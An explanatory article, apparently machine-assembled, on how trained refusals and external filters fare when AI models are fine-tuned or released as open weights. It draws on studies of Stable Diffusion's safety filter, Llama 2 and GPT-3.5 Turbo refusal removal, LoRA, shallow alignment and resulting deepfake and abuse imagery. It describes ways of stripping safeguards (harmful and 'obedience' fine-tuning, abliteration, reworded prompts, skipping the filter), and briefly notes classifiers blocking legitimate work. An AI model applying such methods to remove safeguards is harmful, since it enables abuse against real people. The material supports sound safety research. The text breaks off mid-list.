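# Trained refusals and external filters when AI models are fine-tuned or released as open weights

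## Refusals in the weights, filters around them, and who can change each

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can help with harmful tasks as well as useful ones. Developers have two main ways to prevent harmful help. They can train the model to refuse, which changes the model itself, and they can also run a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests and answers. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish safeguards "baked into" a model's parameters from external ones that monitor and control it in use, and they note that developers increasingly combine the two. The two kinds of safeguard can be affected differently once someone other than the developer can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) or download it and run it on their own hardware.

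### How refusal training changes a model

A model's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine what it outputs. Given some text, the model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of writing. A base model continues whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, a GPT-4 judge rated 68.6% of the answers harmful. Refusal training then adjusts the weights, using human-written demonstrations and human ratings of the model's own answers. This makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't give it a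 list of banned topics. The trained version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave almost no harmful answers to the same instructions.

Refusal training changes the model less than that result suggests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers on this test with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then took the base model, which had received no refusal training, and began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can get most of the effect by making a few opening words likely.

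To test whether training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared the base and trained models token by token along a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. They attribute this to the training signal. People who write demonstrations do not write answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuations that would lower its reward.

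These measurements cover two families of fairly small models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense, but it takes the claim from Qi and colleagues, and its own measurements concern a new design in which the model assesses a request before answering. It is therefore uncertain how far the finding holds for the largest models of 2026.

### One harmful request, two protections

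An external filter is a separate classifier or rule that checks a model's inputs or outputs. A classifier has its own weights, and neither kind of filter uses the model's weights.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. An input classifier first scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, the system returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the model. Otherwise, the request goes to the model, which has been trained to refuse and will most likely begin its answer with something like "I cannot fulfill your request". The model may start to comply if the user has disguised the request, for instance by writing it in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data. An output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. Burglary instructions are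 often recognisable even when the request was indirect, but they are harder to recognise if the user also gets the model to answer in code.

For a harmful answer to arrive, all three checks have to fail:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{input passes}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{input passes}) \times P(\text{output passes} \mid \text{model complies})$$

The conditions in this product matter because a disguise that gets past the input classifier may well get past the trained refusal too. Multiplying failure rates from three separate tests would therefore give too low a figure.

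*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a current system with both layers. Astra is a model with advanced hacking ability, and OpenAI surrounds its trained refusals with system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The middle factor, the share of requests the model does not refuse, thus fell from about 41% to 8.5% on that set, and the classifiers are left to catch the rest. OpenAI warns that the classifiers may also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no evident connection to cybersecurity.

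### Three kinds of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Three of these levels are enough to distinguish trained refusals from external filters.

With a *hosted model*, the user sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. Clever wording may get past a refusal or a filter in one request, but both remain in place for the next.

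*Hosted fine-tuning* also lets customers change the model. As Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model on it in a private environment, and the customer gets a connection to the changed model. The vendor keeps the weights throughout.

With *downloaded weights*, the user has the model itself and the provider has no part in what follows.

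| Access | Who can change the refusals | Who can switch off the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider, and the customer through the training data | The provider |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |

A fine-tuning customer can push the middle factor in the product above towards one, but the provider still controls the outer two. If a model that refused 91.5% of a set of requests stopped refusing altogether, about twelve times as many harmful answers would reach the output classifier. Fine-tuning would not change the classifier, but it can change the kind of text the classifier has to judge.

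The provider of a fine-tuning service also has defences that nobody can apply to a downloaded model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on open-weight models, sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Some strengthen the model before release. Others constrain the fine-tuning while it runs or repair the model afterwards, but these require a provider that controls the training, so only the first kind is available for published weights.

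A person who downloads a model can set both outer factors to one by not running the classifiers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) says developers cannot control inputs and outputs once users hold the weights. An early example of a filter that users could disable is the one released with the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022. Developers also cannot recall copies of published weights that others have stored, but they can undo an update to a hosted model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it returned GPT-4o to an earlier version. A closed model whose weights were stolen would also belong in the last row of the table, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as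 of December 2025.

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it remains when they are copied or released, but further training can remove it. A filter stays in place only where its operator controls the model, though fine-tuning doesn't affect it. Whether each protection lasts depends on the kind of access people have to the model and, for the refusal, on how much work it takes to remove.

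### What fine-tuning does to a refusal

Fine-tuning searches for the change in the weights that makes a set of chosen answers most probable. Qi and colleagues write it in one line in their 2023 paper:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the existing weights and Δθ for the change. Each of the *m* examples has a system prompt *s* (the operator's standing instructions), a user message *u* and a chosen answer *a*. A company that trains a model on its customer-service records and someone who trains it to comply with harmful requests use the same formula with different examples. No term in the sum protects existing refusals, so they survive only to the extent that training on the new answers doesn't change the weights that produce them.

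The logarithm explains why removal can be so fast. An answer that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. The same holds for each token within an answer. Refusal training has made the first words of a compliant answer very improbable, so in harmful fine-tuning those words carry the largest loss and cause the largest corrections. Qi and colleagues observed this in their 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 100 harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps (updates of the weights, each computed from a batch of examples), to 76.4% after four and to 87.9% after six. The probabilities shifted most for the first few tokens, where the earlier comparison had located the refusal.

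Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model, and for large models this takes a lot of hardware. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, gave a cheaper method, whose name stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of two, *B* has two columns and *A* has two rows, and together they hold about 49,000. Hu and colleagues report that a rank this low can be enough for a matrix of this size. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, their method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and in one configuration it cut the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. It performed as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the tasks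 they tried. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) still describes LoRA as a commonly used method. LoRA matters for the durability of refusals because it lets a person change a large model's behaviour without the equipment that built the model.

### Durability as a cost

Anyone who holds the weights can go on training for as long as they like. They can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal signal behind refusals, a technique called abliteration. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a defence can at best make the work onerous. Calling a safeguard "robust" without a figure therefore conveys little. The useful quantity is the price of removing it:

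$$D = \min_{a \in A}\ \{\, \text{cost}(a) \;:\; \text{harm after } a \ge h,\ \ \text{capability after } a \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, C_0 \,\}$$

Durability *D* is the smallest amount of resources with which an attack from a stated set *A* can raise harmful compliance to a level *h* while the model keeps nearly all of its original capability $C_0$. Resources may be measured in examples, training steps, computing time or money.

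The published minimum covers only attacks that somebody has tried, so it can be too high, and broader testing may lower it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested its method in biosecurity against 26 attack configurations, by default with 500 steps each, and found that protection varied with the fine-tuning method. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training text. By contrast, Casper and colleagues report that the best result outside testers have confirmed for safeguards added after pretraining is several hundred steps, though developers of these safeguards often claim thousands or tens of thousands.

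The number of training steps is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because batches differ in size and computing is cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training data could be the harder part, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10% relative to its earlier level. This capability condition excludes models that training has damaged so badly that they comply with every request but are of little use for anything. When the researchers removed the condition from their benchmark, some models scored as highly harmful after an attack although their general abilities had collapsed. This can happen because StrongREJECT, the measure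 of harmfulness, rates answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness, and a confident, detailed answer can still be wrong.

The 10% limit on lost general ability is a convention. Hossain and colleagues found higher harmfulness when they allowed a 20% drop, and they concede that an attack can sometimes succeed without preserving general ability. Somebody who wants help with one narrow task may accept a model that has become worse at everything else. Conversely, a model can keep its score on a general test but never have had the specialised knowledge that a dangerous task requires. Still, without some limit, an attack could count as defeating a defence even if it left the model too damaged to be worth misusing.

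### Malicious users and honest developers

A model can lose its refusals without anyone intending it. Hossain and colleagues call tampering malicious when the person intends to make the model behave harmfully or without restrictions, and accidental when a developer weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for an ordinary purpose. Qi and colleagues observed both in 2023. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals, and fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened them to a lesser extent.

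They offer two explanations for the accidental kind. New training can overwrite what a model learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also be in tension, so that training on examples in which the model always does as the user asks makes it more likely to comply with all requests, including harmful ones.

The last row of the table has different implications for malicious users and honest developers. A malicious user who downloads a model will leave out the filter, so the only obstacle is whatever the original developer built into the weights. An honest developer has no reason to leave the filter out. That developer now operates the model, so a filter in their product keeps working after the refusals have weakened. Casper and colleagues call filters trivial to disable, but also say they can be very valuable to release alongside open weights.

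But an honest developer has to know about the risk to guard against it. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a study assistant for high-school students and relies on the model's original safety training. The assistant may tutor well but have become willing to answer harmful requests unrelated to schoolwork, and tests of its tutoring would not reveal the change. To find out, the company would have to retest the model with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

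## Stable Diffusion, 2022, and the filter shipped with the weights

On 22 August 2022 the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description, or prompt, into an image. Anyone with a good graphics card could download and run it at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced two protections against misuse. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and the software package included a safety classifier by default.

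Stable Diffusion had no trained refusal and no input filter, so it made an image from any prompt, and its only check was on the output.

### How the filter judged an image

The developers published the filter's code but no description of it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code what the filter did.

After the model makes an image, the filter passes it through CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns the image into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, and can do the same with text. A picture of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar embeddings, so the filter can measure how close an image is to an idea without anyone labelling the image.

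The filter stores 17 such embeddings, each made from a word or phrase for something it should block. It compares the image with each of them and blocks the image if any comparison exceeds a preset threshold:

$$\text{block } x \iff \frac{e(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > t_i - \delta \quad \text{for some } i \in \{1,\dots,17\}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of the image and $c_i$ is the embedding of a stored concept. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The thresholds $t_i$ lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The adjustment $\delta$ is normally zero, but it rises to 0.01 if the image is close to one of three "special care" concepts, which makes the filter slightly stricter. If the filter blocks an image, the user gets a black square.

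The developers released the 17 embeddings without the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for long lists of words and looking for exact matches, much as one would guess a weak password. This took about a minute on rented hardware and identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The three special care concepts described children.

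### What the filter missed

The filter's concepts did not include violence or gore, and it let through every violent image the researchers tried, including violent images of children. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's competing DALL·E prohibited at the time. The filter stopped many straightforward requests for nudity, but simple rewording could get around it. Explicit images from one reworded prompt got past the filter about half the time. Rando and colleagues suggested that a better filter might check the parts of an image separately.

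The filter also blocked harmless images. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 results. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's or Penélope Cruz's, or with "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had apparently learned to place pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts. The researchers chose these examples by hand and did not claim to have tested the filter exhaustively, so their results show kinds of error but not how often the filter errs overall.

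Rando and colleagues objected mainly to the lack of documentation. A developer who built a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could not have known that the filter ignored violence, and so had no reason to add a second filter that blocked it. A hidden list could also be used for censorship. And hiding the words gave no security, since a minute of computation revealed most of them. Stable Diffusion's developers replied that they had wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues thought this a valid point but one outweighed by the disadvantages. They also noted that the first release, to researchers only, did not include the filter until three days before the public release.

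### A step in the user's own program

More concepts and better thresholds could in principle have fixed these flaws, but no fix would have stopped people who ran the model themselves from bypassing the filter. The generator and the filter are separate pieces of software. A program on the user's computer runs the generator, then passes the finished image to the filter to check whether it should be shown. The filter has an effect only if that program calls it and acts on the result, and the user controls the program.

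Users could leave the filter out without further training the model or reducing image quality, so it had almost no durability. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence as effectively unenforceable too.

Stability AI presented the filter as a tool for users who wanted one. Its announcement described the classifier's purpose as removing "outputs that may not be desired by the model user" and said that users could readily adjust its parameters.

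The filter helped people who left it on. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, built it into its Diffusers library, a common way of running Stable Diffusion. If the model produced an explicit image from an innocent prompt, the filter usually kept people who used the library's default settings from seeing it. It occasionally blocked harmless images too. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes getting a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. The filter was also useful to people who showed the model's images to others. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a forum thread about the next version, the operator of a Twitter bot noticed that the filter was now off by default and asked how to restore it. However, Rando and colleagues judged the filter unsuitable for applications that need a high standard of safety.

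People could pay to use the same model online with content filters, or download it for free and use it without them, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*.

### Filtering the training data instead

Rando and colleagues had argued that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. The first version of Stable Diffusion gave some reason to think so, because its developers had trained it on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images that included a lot of pornography. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) notes that the collection also contained some illegal images of child abuse.

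Stability AI changed the training data for the next version, in November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company used a classifier to remove adult content from the images before training. Because this pretraining data filtering is finished before the model exists, people who download the weights can't switch it off. The cut-off was strict. Microsoft, which offers version 2.1 in its model catalogue, gives it as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and calls it conservative.

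Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW ("not safe for work") here means sexually explicit. Image models can combine things they have only seen separately, so a model that has learned what children and sexual acts look like may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. To prevent this, a developer has to remove one or the other from the training data.

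Many users on Reddit and Discord accused the company of censorship and of betraying the open-source community, Artnet News reported. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque answered that anybody who wanted the missing material could fine-tune it back in, and compared the model to a pizza base on which users put their own toppings. He accurately described how people used open image models, but in doing so he also conceded that users could undo the new protection.

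Users also complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, because the data filter had discarded so many harmless pictures of them. Within weeks, Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had listened to users and made the filter less aggressive. It produced version 2.1 by training 2.0 further on the more loosely filtered data.

The filtering also did not remove the ability to make sexual images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that version 2.0 could still generate nudity. *MACE* (2024) compared versions 1.4 and 2.1 on 4,703 test prompts and found that 2.1 produced only slightly less explicit content. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found nudity in the output of 2.1. The looser filter used for 2.1 partly explains its results. All three papers propose competing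 methods and use the retrained model as a baseline, but they agree that it could still produce explicit images.

### What fine-tuning can put back

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) measured how much a data filter still protects once people can change the weights. They trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch, with and without filtering. The filter removed pictures of children rather than adult content, because "child" is easier to define. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested whether the models could generate a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses.

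Their measure was the number of images a user must generate to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, this is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

The best automatic detector that Creţu and colleagues tried found about 94% of the pictures of children, which in a dataset of billions would leave millions behind. With ordinary prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and 9 on the other. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little over one in five, so the concept had become rarer but still appeared often. They then fine-tuned the filtered models, which took 16 minutes on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, one model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra attempts.

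A better detector would not have solved this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the training data could not have included it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses, a combination the fine-tuning was not specifically meant to teach. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

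"None" may be too strong. The experiment used a stand-in, and models trained on far less data than commercial ones. It also measured how easily a competent person can restore a concept, but not how many people will try. Kamachee and colleagues argue that added friction reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that careful choice of training data can make a model more resistant to later fine-tuning, but they rely on *Deep Ignorance*, a study of language models and dangerous scientific knowledge. These findings may be compatible, because data filtering seems to last longer when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets simpler tendencies, according to Casper and colleagues. A visual concept that a small set of pictures can convey is probably closer to the simpler tendencies, and so easier to restore.

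### Harm from modified image models

Users began modifying the first version within weeks of its release. DreamBooth, a technique published in September 2022, let them use a handful of photographs to teach the model a particular person's appearance. Others fine-tuned the model on pornography and built simple interfaces for the resulting models. Kamachee and colleagues describe how misuse at first mostly targeted celebrities, then spread to people who had only a few pictures of themselves on social media.

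In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 models on two public repositories that had been modified to depict identifiable people. These models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96% targeted women, and the descriptions of many signalled sexual use. Most were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model, and making one could take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The researchers read descriptions and generated no images, so they could not say how many abusive images the models had produced. They also could not count models shared privately.

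The evidence on child abuse imagery comes mainly from organisations that search for it. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that showed realistic child sexual abuse. Videos made up 3,443 of these, up from 13 in 2024. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 models that offenders had adapted to produce such material, including some that reproduced the likeness of known victims.

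These totals are an uncertain measure of growth. They depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the Internet Watch Foundation cautions in its annual data page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. In the United States, reports involving generative AI to the national hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues, but these include grooming guides and "nudify" apps as well as images. Neither set of figures is broken down by the model that made the material, so it is impossible to say what share comes from Stable Diffusion.

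There is better evidence about the type of model offenders use. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders, because they run offline and without moderation. Some of the forums it watches ban members who use hosted services, for fear that the provider could trace them. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL·E 2, a hosted model released four months before Stable Diffusion, to make intimate images of particular people. OpenAI had filtered the training data and also checked prompts and the resulting images on its own servers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one measure. Researchers got some explicit images past those checks, but only through OpenAI's servers, where the company could suspend their accounts and change the filter.

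## Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023, and fine-tuning on ten to a hundred examples

Unlike Stable Diffusion, the chat models of 2023 were trained to refuse some requests. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and suggested in its user guide that the model be fine-tuned for custom products. In August, OpenAI began to offer hosted fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. In October, Qi and colleagues published tests of how fine-tuning affected both models' refusals.

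The researchers did their own fine-tuning of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where they could choose only the training examples and the number of passes over them. Their results therefore cover both downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of training data

The researchers sorted the prohibited uses listed in Meta's and OpenAI's policies into 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and collected 30 harmful requests for each, 330 in all. GPT-4 used the policy, the request, the model's answer and a scoring guide to score each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it leaves out answers that were only partly harmful.

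For each dataset, the researchers used the same system prompt before and after training, so a different prompt could not have caused a change in the rate. The system prompts differed between datasets, so the starting rates differ too.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
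| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The openly harmful data consisted of harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such pairs cost less than $0.20. Before the training, about 6 of its 330 answers received the top score, and afterwards about 293 did. None of the training pairs appeared in the test, so the model's compliance had generalised beyond the requests it was trained on. Llama-2 needed more examples before 80% of its answers received the top score, but its ten-example run updated the weights only five times. Going from 50 examples to 100 made little difference to either model.

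Screening what customers upload can miss data that weakens a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no toxic content, in which the model takes on the identity of a completely obedient assistant and carries out harmless tasks. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The number of passes over the data mattered more here. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's peaked at 72.1% after five. The researchers kept the obedient identity in the standing instructions when they tested the models, but before training, those instructions alone had produced no answers with the top harmfulness score.

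The ordinary datasets did less damage, but the rate of harmful responses still rose in every case. These datasets pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and the models were trained on each for a single pass. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safeguards weakened most. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these categories less thoroughly, but they could not rule out an effect of the pretraining data.

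### Larger models for under $200

Seven billion weights is small for a language model, and fine-tuning might have removed fewer of a larger model's refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, using all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion weights). They combined LoRA with a method that stores the frozen weights at lower precision, which let them train the largest model on a single graphics processor. The whole budget, including generating the training data, was under $200.

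The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. After fine-tuning, it refused 5, or 0.6%. It also answered most of another 103 requests involving copyright, a subject the training data didn't cover. A person read all 886 answers to catch refusals that an automatic search for stock phrases had missed. Counting refusals is a looser measure than the one Qi and colleagues used, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. Lermen and colleagues also gave the model two multiple-choice tests to check that it had kept its abilities. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

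They did not publish the modified weights, the dataset or the exact method, but this did little to limit access to the technique. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals of Meta's next model with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and those of the 8-billion version in five minutes for less than $0.50. It estimates that the computing time for such an attack fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Most people would not need to repeat the training, because the result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their copy of the model.

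Meta put far more work into training Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests than it took to remove the refusals. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on the model, describes training on demonstrations of safe answers to adversarial requests, followed by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety. Meta then instructed the model to answer safely and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. Qi and colleagues estimate that this kind of safety training uses thousands or millions of examples, while their attack used at most a hundred.

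### Why a few examples are enough

Harmful fine-tuning first raises the probability of a harmful answer's opening words, because refusal training has made them so improbable. This does not explain why changing the opening is enough to produce the rest of the answer, which may run to hundreds of words.

Qi and colleagues addressed this in 2024. Let *x* be a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer, with $h_1$ its first token. The probability that the model gives this answer is

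$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. For example, if the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the product is 0.0009, and the model will almost never give the harmful answer. If fine-tuning then raises the first factor to 0.9, the product rises to 0.81. The fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the model anything about the rest of the answer.

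Real models seem to work much like this, since the token-by-token comparison had found that safety-trained and base models differ mainly at the start of a harmful answer. To test the consequence, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue, without changing any of its weights. The openings came from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning in 2023. Llama's answers were harmful 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% of the time with forty. Safety training had left much of the model's ability to continue a harmful answer in place.

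They then tried to make the refusals deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests whose answers began with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switched to a refusal. They also mixed in harmless instructions, which kept the model useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

| Test | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, deepened model |
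|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Deeper training protected the model well against supplied openings and ordinary fine-tuning. It also helped against jailbreaks that add an optimised string of text to the request, though those still succeeded almost one time in five. It failed against harmful fine-tuning, with more than half the answers harmful after training on the same 100 examples. Presumably this is because fine-tuning corrects every token in the answer, so spreading a refusal over 100 tokens only gives the attacker's training more tokens to correct. The researchers could not repeat Meta's safety training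 from scratch and had to add their examples to a finished model, so they may have underestimated what deeper training can do.

The best evidence that the opening words matter so much comes from a modified fine-tuning method that limits how far training can shift each token's probability. Training on the 100 harmful examples produced a harmfulness rate of 4.6% when the limit was tight on the first five tokens and loose on the rest, compared with 86.2% when it was loose on every token. Like other constraints on training, this method could protect only a hosted model.

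According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmful answers become easier to detect from a model's internal state the longer they go on, although the model's words don't reveal this. The shallow part may therefore be the link between recognising harm and stopping, rather than the recognition itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of safety training with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The staged training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. This made the models more robust when someone supplied the opening of an answer, but given the 2024 results, it may not also protect them against harmful fine-tuning.

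### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals even though the data contains no harmful answers. Qi and colleagues noticed in 2024 that chat models learn to open helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". Datasets of summaries or database queries omit such phrases, so fine-tuning on them makes large corrections to the first few tokens of the model's answers. Refusals also depend on those tokens, so the corrections may disrupt refusals by accident.

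When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten updates, then only to 25.5% after more than 600. Starting with very small updates and increasing their size over the first ten limited the rise. With this precaution, standard fine-tuning on the summaries ended with a rate of 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned the task equally well. This protects honest developers who know to use it, but it does not stop an attacker. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the rate was 89.4% with the precaution and 88.9% without it.

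Another precaution is to mix refusals into the training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues added 500 examples of refused requests to the Alpaca dataset. After fine-tuning on the mixture, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 19.7%, compared with 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of refusals did not lower the rate further.

Some datasets that seem harmless may also contain harmful samples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports such samples in the training data of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Retraining LLaVA without them only partly restored its safety, so contamination cannot fully explain the loss.

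Not every model loses its refusals in this way. In the 2024 experiments, Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT never exceeded 3% after training on summaries, database queries or school mathematics, though the researchers trained it with smaller updates than Llama-2. More recent results for a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, disagree sharply:

- *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports fine-tuning it on 1,000 safe answers, many of which were themselves refusals. Its compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 0% to 86%.
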